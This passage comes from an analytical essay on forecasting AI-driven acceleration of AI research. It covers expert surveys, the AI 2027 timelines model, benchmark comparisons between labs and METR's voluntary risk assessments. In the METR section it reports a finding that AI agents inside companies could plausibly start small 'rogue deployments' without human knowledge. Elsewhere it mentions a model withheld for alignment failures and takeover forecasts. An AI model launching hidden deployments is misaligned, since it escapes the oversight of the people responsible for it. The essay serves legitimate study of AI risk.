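Surveys avoid these modelling problems by asking people directly, but the answers depend heavily on the wording. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* reports the 2025 pilot, in which experts gave a median 20% chance of at least a threefold acceleration over some two-year period before 2029, and superforecasters gave 8%. Spread evenly over the roughly 40 months to the deadline, these chances come to about 6.5% and 2.5% a year. An even spread is unrealistic, though, because most forecasters who expect such an acceleration expect it late in the window.

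This is a forecast about the field, because it doesn't matter which company's models produce the growth. The respondents also gave forecasts that assumed AI systems would become better than human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month. Under that assumption, the superforecasters' median rose from 8% to 18%, while the experts' barely moved, to 20.5%, so the two groups nearly agreed on how likely the acceleration would be given such systems. If the acceleration can happen only after AI passes that test, the superforecasters' two figures imply that they gave it at most a 44% chance of passing (8 divided by 18), although group medians don't combine exactly this way. Neither group thought that AI beating people on day-long research tasks would be informative, since many already expected it by 2027.

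Some of the pilot's "experts" were only loosely qualified. Of the eight, one had a doctorate in computer science, one had a master's degree in a related area, and three more had done research in machine learning. The survey also closed before the evidence of acceleration inside companies appeared. Even so, its question is the best defined in any of these surveys.

A larger set of surveys, run by Katja Grace and colleagues at the research group AI Impacts, has asked thousands of published AI researchers how likely it is that AI will be vastly better than humans at all professions two years after human-level AI exists. The median answer is 10%. This estimate also applies to the whole field, not to a single project, and it has no calendar date. Someone who combines it with a 30% chance of human-level AI by the end of 2028 would get at least a 3% chance of vastly better AI by the end of 2030.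 The estimate may be a poor guide to takeoff, because AI could automate its own research well before it matched people at every profession, and the period of fast progress might then happen before the survey's two years begin.

For *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. They report that many leading AI researchers expect AI to change the world more than any earlier technology did, because it could automate its own research. The interviews help explain why people give the numbers they do, but don't provide a probability for any one company.

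*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models the whole economy rather than only AI companies. In this model, advances in one area of research help the others, and higher output pays for more research. In the paper's simulation, complete automation of software research, plus 5% automation elsewhere, leads to runaway growth within six years. A company gets a smaller version of the funding effect when its sales pay for chips, but most of the gains in other sectors go to other people, so the six-year result isn't a forecast for any one company.

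### The AI 2027 forecasts

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, makes the forecasts that come closest to a claim about one project. Its milestones are defined by what happens inside a company. An "Automated Coder" is an AI good enough that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A "Superhuman AI Researcher" is an AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than have a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. The group uses a model to estimate how much effective compute each milestone needs and when the leading company will have it, allowing for AI's help with the research.

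The estimate has moved a lot. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's earlier model had, largely because it assumed AI would speed up research less before coding was fully automated. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The August update, which introduced the extrapolation of uplift, moved the dates only slightly.

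The revision was much larger after METR's November report. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows development much. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, and Lifland's median had been around 2030. Starting from METR's twofold speed-up and, like METR, attributing 80% of the acceleration to AI, they estimate an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7, which is five months ahead of the original *AI 2027* scenario. According to Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time*, they also give a 35–65% chance of AI able to automate all white-collar work arriving before 2028.

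Kokotajlo had given only about a 4% chance to the kind of acceleration that METR found. When something a forecaster thought so unlikely happens, a big revision is correct unless the finding is wrong, so a three-year change in a median after one report can be justified even though it looks excessive. METR's range of 1.3 to 3, and the redactions behind it, leave some chance that the finding is wrong. Mowshowitz thinks that some forecasters are overreacting and that others should have moved months earlier. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under".

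The model also has a weakness that new data can't fix quickly. Before August, it relied on METR's measure of the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, and on whether that length grows faster than exponentially. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) argues that one parameter, which controls how much harder each doubling of task length gets, could move the date of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's simpler model has 8 parameters instead of 33. Its forecast of about 2032 was made in February, before the evidence from inside Anthropic, and is probably too late now. Lifland and colleagues had accepted much of METR's criticism by August, when they wrote that nobody knows what task length corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite length does.

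The forecast assumes no slowdown, so the overall chance may be lower. Someone who accepts a 60% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 without a slowdown, but sees a 30% chance of a slowdown big enough to prevent it, would put the overall chance at 42%. Two people could therefore quote different figures while agreeing on every technical question.

Other forecasters have given even shorter timelines. Mowshowitz reports that Paul Christiano, who argued against Yudkowsky that takeoff would be gradual, now thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months. Mother Jones describes forecasts of disaster by May as outliers and says most people worried about such extreme risks still expect them to be a few years away. These forecasts are about losing control of AI in general rather than one company's takeoff, and they include a judgement about whether the AI would be hostile.

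### Why the leader doesn't inherit the forecast

Suppose the AI Futures Project's forecast gives a 50% chance that whichever company leads will have a Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2027, and that Company A has a 60% chance of being that company. Multiplying the two gives a 30% chance that A gets there first. A's stand-alone risk is higher, because A might also get there second. If A follows before the deadline in half of the 20% of cases where a rival is first, its stand-alone risk is 30% + 10% = 40%.

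Even the 30% is inaccurate, because it treats A's chance of leading as unrelated to the chance of reaching the milestone. Suppose there is an even chance that A's recent speed-up will last. If it does, the chance of reaching the milestone is 70% and A's chance of leading is 80%. If it doesn't, those chances are 30% and 40%. The averages are still 50% and 60%, but A's chance of reaching the milestone first is 34%.

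A survey of the field also doesn't show how much of the risk comes from a particular company, such as Anthropic or OpenAI. The pilot's 20% covers every possible source of acceleration, including a new method from an unknown team and a group of companies that all speed up together without any of them pulling ahead. Dividing that total among projects requires information about how their risks overlap. Assigning the full 20% to the leader and a smaller number to everyone else isn't justified either, because the leader might be ahead for reasons unrelated to AI doing its research.

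People also make the opposite mistake and read one company's speed-up as the field's. If Anthropic's pace doubled partly because it was catching up with rivals, that part of the speed-up will end once it has caught up, so extrapolating it would make both forecasts too early. Applying the feedback model's field-wide $\lambda$ and $\beta$ to one company can mislead similarly. Suppose a company finds half of its improvements itself and gets the rest from outside. If AI triples the pace of its own research while the rest of the world stays at the old pace, the company's progress only doubles.

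### Asking about a named project

Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, by Ryan Greenblatt, is the best worked example of making a company-related forecast testable. Anthropic had told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. Greenblatt translated the description into checkable capabilities, such as AI that can do virtually all AI research without human help at least as fast as people could. He set the deadline at the start of July 2027, guessed that Anthropic meant a probability of about 50%, and put his own at 6%. The prediction came from one company but was about AI in general, so a rival's system could also have fulfilled it.

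Greenblatt also worked backwards from powerful AI in March 2027 and estimated that, on that path, AI should speed up research engineers by about 1.8 times in March 2026, almost 3 times in June and about 5 times in September. He later estimated a speedup of 1.55 times at Anthropic in the spring, and Thomas Kwa estimated 2.5 times for the second quarter. Both estimates cover more staff than just engineers, so the comparison is rough, but the real path has been much closer to the aggressive one than a 6% chance would suggest. Intermediate predictions like these let people change their minds before the deadline.

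Choosing the measure takes as much care as choosing the deadline. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, point out that capability benchmarks, which provide most of the existing data, may not reflect how much research AI does inside companies. Anthropic's acceleration threshold at least concerns a named company, but it would make a poor forecasting question without a fixed baseline period and someone other than Anthropic to measure it.

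A usable question might be, "Will Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones, gain as many points on a named capability index in some six-month period before 1 January 2029 as they gained from March 2024 to October 2025?" An outside assessor with access to the scores would decide the answer. The earlier period is 19 months long, so the answer is yes if progress averages a little over three times its old pace for six months. On METR's slopes, this means a gain of about 24 points in six months, compared with about 15 at the present rate.

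The answer could still depend on details the question leaves open. The question needs a rule for what happens if Anthropic merges with another company, a government takes over its research, or somebody steals its models and continues the work. It also has to specify whether acceleration from a large purchase of chips counts, or only acceleration that AI causes. Forecasters need to know beforehand whether the question resolves as "no" or is cancelled if METR loses its access or Anthropic redacts the relevant scores. The index could also run out of hard tasks just as progress became fastest, which would make a takeoff look like a slowdown.

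An estimate of 10% on this question couldn't be compared directly with one of 20% on METR's pilot question, even if the same person made both. The questions use different measures of progress, different baselines and different lengths of acceleration. To work out how much of the field's risk comes from Anthropic, a forecaster would have to ask the same question about several companies, and then estimate the chance that none of them meets the threshold.

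## How do the leading projects compare?

Comparing forecasts for several companies requires similar evidence about each, and the public evidence is very uneven. Benchmark scores are available for almost every major developer. METR has estimated Anthropic's speed-up using internal data, and Google has published a much briefer estimate of its own. For most other projects, outsiders have little more than benchmark scores.

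### What the public scores show

The Epoch Capabilities Index is the best starting point because it puts the main developers on one scale. Epoch AI finds that the highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. The table shows each developer's highest-scoring release in Epoch's September 1, 2026 data, and how much earlier the first model with at least that score came out.

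| Developer | Best-scoring release | Score | Time behind the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | 162.5 | Set the record |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro, April 2026 | 161.7 | Set the record |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 157.3 | 4.4 months |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.7 Flash, August 2026 | 157.1 | 5.3 months |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.8 Max, August 2026 | 156.4 | 4.9 months |
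| xAI | Grok 4.6, August 2026 | 156.2 | 6.2 months |
| DeepSeek | V4 Pro, August 2026 | 155.2 | 6.2 months |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2, August 2026 | 155.2 | 5.9 months |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 152.0 | 6.9 months |

Each score is uncertain by about two and a half points either way, which is roughly two months of progress, so the order of the six developers from Moonshot to Meta means little.

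OpenAI set 10 of the 13 records between September 2024 and June 2026. Google set two, but OpenAI took the record back after 16 and 23 days. Anthropic set none until Claude Fable 5. If one project had pulled far ahead by then, the lead wasn't visible in its public models.

Several of the strongest Chinese models, including DeepSeek's V4 Pro, are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run them. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had almost exactly the same score as V4 Pro eight months earlier, and GPT-5.3 Codex passed that score two months later, so V4 Pro was six to eight months behind. The best Chinese model in these data, Moonshot's Kimi K3, was about four and a half months behind. By November the record was 17 points above Kimi K3's score, more than a year of progress at 14 points a year, but Kimi K3 dates from July and Moonshot has since released a newer model.

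The size of the gap also depends on who writes the test. In October the company Artificial Analysis overhauled its index of AI models. According to Hospodářské noviny's *Google má opět nejlepší AI na světě*, the new version has a large share of secret and deliberately ambiguous tasks, and the scores of Chinese open models fell by tens of percent overnight, although the models hadn't changed. Perhaps the old tests overstated the abilities of models whose developers trained towards public benchmarks, or perhaps the new ones favour expensive American systems, as the newspaper suggests.

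### A five-point lead

On November 9, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on Epoch's index. The previous best was 169, by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. At 14 points a year, the difference is

$$\frac{174-169}{14}\times 12\approx 4.3\text{ months}$$

By November 17, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it. Mowshowitz's *AI #195* also puts the two level on this index, but it puts Astra three points behind on the Artificial Analysis index.

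Anthropic was about four months ahead by one measure and about a week ahead by another. The four months are how long the field would take, at its recent average pace, to get from one released model to the other, not Anthropic's lead time. OpenAI can't have done four months of work in eight days, so it must have had GPT-6.2 Astra nearly finished when Anthropic released Fable 5.2.

Companies choose release dates partly based on safety testing, marketing and the supply of chips to serve customers, so the eight days between releases isn't the true lead time either. Anthropic might have finished its model two months before OpenAI finished its own, or two months after.

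The four-month figure is also imprecise. If both scores have the same uncertainty as Claude Fable 5's, about 3.2 points either way, and the errors are independent, the gap is 5 points plus or minus 4.5, or two weeks to eight months at the old pace. If the frontier is now moving at 24 points a year, the central estimate falls to two and a half months.

### Anthropic, OpenAI and the field

The public scores also allow a crude version of METR's speed-up calculation for Anthropic and OpenAI. The table shows each company's best released score at the end of February 2024 and the end of September 2025, a period that roughly matches METR's baseline, and at two later dates. It uses a score of 174 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

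| Points gained per year | February 2024 to September 2025 | September 2025 to August 2026 | September 2025 to November 17, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 12.9 | 17.0 | 23.9 |
| OpenAI | 15.0 | 12.8 | 21.2 |

Using data up to November, Anthropic's speed-up is 1.9 and OpenAI's is 1.4. OpenAI was three points ahead in September 2025 and the two are now level, so some of Anthropic's extra acceleration is catching up. But using data only up to the end of August, Anthropic's speed-up is 1.3 and OpenAI's is 0.85, which is a slowdown. All of OpenAI's apparent acceleration comes from eleven weeks of releases. METR's estimate for Anthropic uses many more models, including unreleased ones, so it deserves more weight than either of these estimates.

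The 29 points a year in METR's graph and the field's 14 don't show that Anthropic is moving twice as fast as everyone else, because the two figures come from different scales. Epoch sets the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points, but Todd was told in the spring that Anthropic had given 130 to the later version of that model, which scores 134.3 on Epoch's scale. If Anthropic also sets GPT-5 at 150, as Epoch does, one of its points equals 0.79 of an Epoch point. METR's slopes of 15 and 29 would then be about 12 and 23, close to the 13 and 24 in the table. Anthropic may have corrected this since. A stretched scale doesn't change the ratio of Anthropic's two slopes, but it does mean that its points can't be compared directly with another company's.

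Comparisons between companies also depend on which skills are tested. *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that Claude models score higher on software tests, and lower on mathematics tests, than their general scores would suggest, though the gap in mathematics may be narrowing. Todd thinks that coding over long tasks matters more than mathematics for starting a feedback loop. If so, a general index understates Anthropic's progress on the skills that matter most for takeoff, relative to a company with the same score but stronger mathematics.

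The field as a whole has sped up too, at least on three of the four capability measures that Epoch AI tested in April 2026. On those three, reasoning models brought a one-off jump and a trend two to three times as fast as before. The fourth, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code without outside tools, and companies haven't focused their training on that kind of work.

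The other three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically and companies can train models on the results. WeirdML had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change could have gone undetected, but its result is still a reason to doubt that the field sped up equally on all tasks.

That test came before the strongest evidence of a further acceleration. In June, Claude Fable 5 was almost exactly on Epoch's trend line. The same line predicts a score of 168 for November 9, with a 90% prediction interval of about 164 to 174, so a score of at least 174 had only about a one in twenty chance. Two companies reached 174 within eight days of each other. This is better evidence that the field has sped up again than that one project has pulled ahead, although both companies might just have happened to finish unusually large training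 runs at the same time.

The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body, judged that recent models, including Anthropic's Mythos, were in line with long-term trends. It cited a software test on which forecasters had expected a score of 87% by early 2026. The leading models scored about 80%, and Mythos 93%. But scores can't exceed 100%, so they would bunch up near the top even if progress were accelerating sharply. The judgement also predates the autumn's releases.

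### Google's two accounts

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", though AI is automating some parts of the work while humans remain involved. A Russian news story, *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), gives the figures behind the report. Google surveyed 12 senior managers and specialists, and AI writes more than 75% of Google DeepMind's production code. The share of code changes that staff hand over entirely to AI agents rose from 7.5% in April to 11.9% in September. The other 88% or so still need a human, who may contribute directly or only correct the agent's course, according to Tamindir's *Google, Kendi Gemini Modelleri İçin Yapay Zeka Kullanmaya Başladı* (2026).

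Google also tracks its models on an internal index of 92 tests. The index rose by 0.091 points per month before April 2026 and 0.118 per month afterwards. Google reports that the difference is not statistically significant and attributes Argon's above-trend score to more investment and computing power.

On those numbers, Google's own central estimate is a speed-up of 1.3. "Not significant" means that chance could explain the difference, and even a real acceleration would be hard to confirm with about six months of data since April. METR's range for Anthropic is 1.3 to 3. The two companies could therefore have the same true speed-up, even though Google reports none and METR found that Anthropic had doubled its pace.

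The choice of April also makes a low figure more likely. If a company sped up by half in October 2025 and held that pace, comparing the months after April 2026 with the twelve months before would show a speed-up of 1.2 times instead of 1.5, because half of the baseline would already be at the faster pace. METR's baseline for Anthropic avoids this problem because it ends in October 2025.

Six weeks after the Argon report, the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different impression in a Financial Times interview. He credited advances in recursive self-improvement for faster model development and performance gains, according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026). He did not quantify the effect, according to unwire.hk's *AI 自我改進帶動 Gemini 能力躍升 Google DeepMind 主管稱仍須保留人類監督* (2026).

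Kavukcuoglu and the report may both be right. The report covers the period up to Argon, and Google released three more Gemini 4 models before the interview. Releasing four models in seven weeks is a faster schedule, but that doesn't necessarily mean capability is improving faster. AI could also be a major factor in recent gains without making the whole company much faster, if the gains would otherwise have slowed as new ideas got harder to find.

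But the two statements also had different audiences. Reporting a significant acceleration would have brought Google close to its own threshold, while telling investors that its models help to build their successors makes the company look competitive. Google's other leaders also disagree in public. In Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google*, Pichai, Google's chief executive, says the company is "pretty far from the end state" of recursive self-improvement, while the co-founder Sergey Brin says it is starting to get onto that treadmill. A measured slope of 1.3 with no published error range is only slightly more informative than any of these remarks.

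Outsiders have guessed no better. In July, Alberto's *The Actual Reason Why Google “Fell Out” of the AI Race* argued that Google had deliberately withdrawn from the race to automate AI research because its AI chief at the time, Demis Hassabis, was betting on systems that simulate the physical world. Kavukcuoglu replaced Hassabis as head of the lab in August and by the end of November was crediting self-improvement for Google's progress.

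### Automation, chips and unreleased models

Companies measure research automation differently, so their figures aren't directly comparable. AI completes 26% of Anthropic's R&D work from a high-level prompt, and agents handle 11.9% of Google's code changes on their own. This doesn't necessarily mean Anthropic is twice as automated, because its figure covers all R&D work and allows human oversight, while Google's covers only code changes and excludes any that needed human steering.

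The share of code that AI writes is closer to a common measure. Scientific American reports that it is over 80% at Anthropic, and at Google it is over 75%. But Pichai calls Google's figure meaningless now, since AI influences every part of the code its staff touch. Once AI writes most of a company's code, the share is also a poor guide to whether people there still choose every experiment.

For OpenAI, the public evidence consists mostly of remarks. Latent Space reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called GPT-6 Astra the automated research intern he had wanted. Alberto's essay repeats OpenAI's statement that GPT-5.6 Sol "autonomously post-trained" a smaller model, meaning it carried out the later stages of that model's training. Post-training is a substantial piece of AI research, but "autonomously" could mean anything from running a recipe that people wrote to devising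 a new one.

Computing power is also hard to compare. Mathur (2026), in *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*, reports that Google's parent company, Alphabet, expects to spend about $205 billion on AI infrastructure and related initiatives this year. That total includes the cost of serving customers and of chips that Google rents out, so it doesn't show how many chips Google's researchers have for experiments. In Big Technology's *Far from RSI?*, Pichai says that every company is short of chips and that Google is giving up cloud revenue to support frontier AI development. Today's chip supply reflects orders made in 2024, so if he's right, the amount a company diverts from customers to research may matter more over the next year than its total spending.

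Unreleased models make the public rankings even less reliable. In August, Google's best public score was slightly below Moonshot's, and it came from a Flash model, part of Google's cheaper, faster line. Within about two months, Gemini 4 Carbon led the Artificial Analysis index with 59, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 58 and GPT-6 Astra with 57, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026). Google can't have made that jump from scratch in that time, so the August ranking understated its position because its stronger models weren't out yet.

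A company can also look weaker because it held a model back for good reasons. OpenAI had to withdraw what would have been GPT-6.1 Astra because of alignment failures, as Mowshowitz's *AI #188* describes. Its researchers presumably learned from that model, but the model never added to OpenAI's public scores. Brin said in a video recorded in October that Google would be a couple of models ahead of Argon by the time people saw the video.

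Holding back a model hides more progress when progress is faster. A company that holds its best model for three months hides 3.5 points of progress at a rate of 14 points a year, and 6 points at 24 a year. Six points is more than the lead Fable 5.2 opened on November 9.

### METR's report on four companies

METR has come closest to examining several projects on the same terms. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. They also shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally, and about trends in the pace of progress. METR assessed each company as a whole, not one model at a time, and wrote a private report for each.

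The public report gives one overall conclusion, that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity in February and March to start small "rogue deployments" (groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission), but lacked the means to make them highly robust. METR expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months.

That finding concerns loss of control, and it neither estimates any company's chance of a takeoff nor ranks the companies. METR says that it made efforts "not to invite salient comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety", because its work depends on good relationships with them. Any company could leave silently before approving the use of its non-public information, and could redact or anonymise that information. METR publicly noted a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly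 relevant to its conclusions. It also sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant.

A reader replied under METR's summary that these are structural limits of voluntary evaluation, because the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. The objection is fair, and METR itself says that the pilot wasn't designed to provide robust accountability. Careful writing also can't fix the problem of companies leaving silently. If a fifth company had joined and then left because its results looked bad, the published report would have looked exactly the same.

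An industry-level finding can also hide a dangerous project. If three companies each had a 2% chance of some serious failure and a fourth had a 14% chance, the average would be 5%, which overstates the risk at the first three and greatly understates it at the fourth. Governments deciding which companies to inspect would need the four separate numbers.

METR has a better defence for not ranking the companies than its need for good relations, though it doesn't make this argument itself. As long as access is voluntary and unequal, a ranking would penalize the companies that disclose most. Anthropic later opened its internal data to METR, which found that Anthropic's pace had doubled, while Google assessed itself and reported no significant acceleration. A reader who took both findings at face value would conclude that Anthropic is the more dangerous project, and other companies might conclude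 that it's safer not to give METR access.

The companies in the pilot had no right to approve the final publication, which was an important gain for METR. METR plans a similar exercise for late 2026. It lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as the companies it has worked with on pilot risk assessments. The list does not include xAI or any Chinese developer.

### What a fair comparison would need

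The table sets out the main evidence side by side. Reading along a row shows how rarely two companies' entries measure the same thing.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Chinese developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best public score on Epoch's index | 174 in November | About 174 in November | 157 in August, before Gemini 4 | 157 in July (Moonshot) |
| Speed-up | About 2 (METR, including unreleased models) | 0.85 or 1.4 from public scores, depending on the end date | 1.3 on its own index, not statistically significant | No outside estimate |
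| Research automation | 26% of R&D work from a high-level prompt | Remarks by staff | 11.9% of code changes fully delegated | Little public evidence |
| Computing power | About 30,000 agents working at once on one platform | About 10^13 tokens a day (Chan and colleagues) | Alphabet's $205 billion budget, for all uses | Little public evidence |
| Unreleased models | Three finished between July and October | At least one withdrawn | "A couple" ahead of Argon, according to Brin | Unknown |
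| Outside access | METR's pilot, then 11 weeks with internal data | METR's pilot | METR's pilot | Not in METR's pilot |

A fair comparison would test every company's models on the same mix of tasks and score them on the same scale. It should keep at least some of the tasks secret so that no company can train on them, and it should report results for AI research and software separately from the general score.

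The companies would also have to use the same baseline period. Anthropic's 24 points a year is 1.9 times its own earlier pace, but four times the 6 points a year that Epoch gives for non-reasoning models across the field. Either baseline is defensible, but speed-ups measured against different baselines couldn't be compared.

The scores would have to include internal models, dated by when training finished. An assessor could test the strongest model, released or not, that each company had on a set day, such as the last day of each quarter. This would have settled whether Anthropic was four months ahead of OpenAI on November 9, level with it, or behind.

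Companies would also have to state how much computing power their researchers had for experiments and training. Under Greenblatt's formula, a company makes software progress twice as fast if its researchers become twice as productive and it doubles its experiment chips, or if its researchers become 3.5 times as productive while its supply of chips stays the same. AI would be contributing much more in the second case, so that company would be closer to a loop that keeps going without new data centres.

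Finally, the assessor would need the same access to every company, under the same redaction rules. The published comparison should list any company that refused or withdrew, because a blank entry could otherwise mean either that the company had nothing to report or that it had a great deal to hide.
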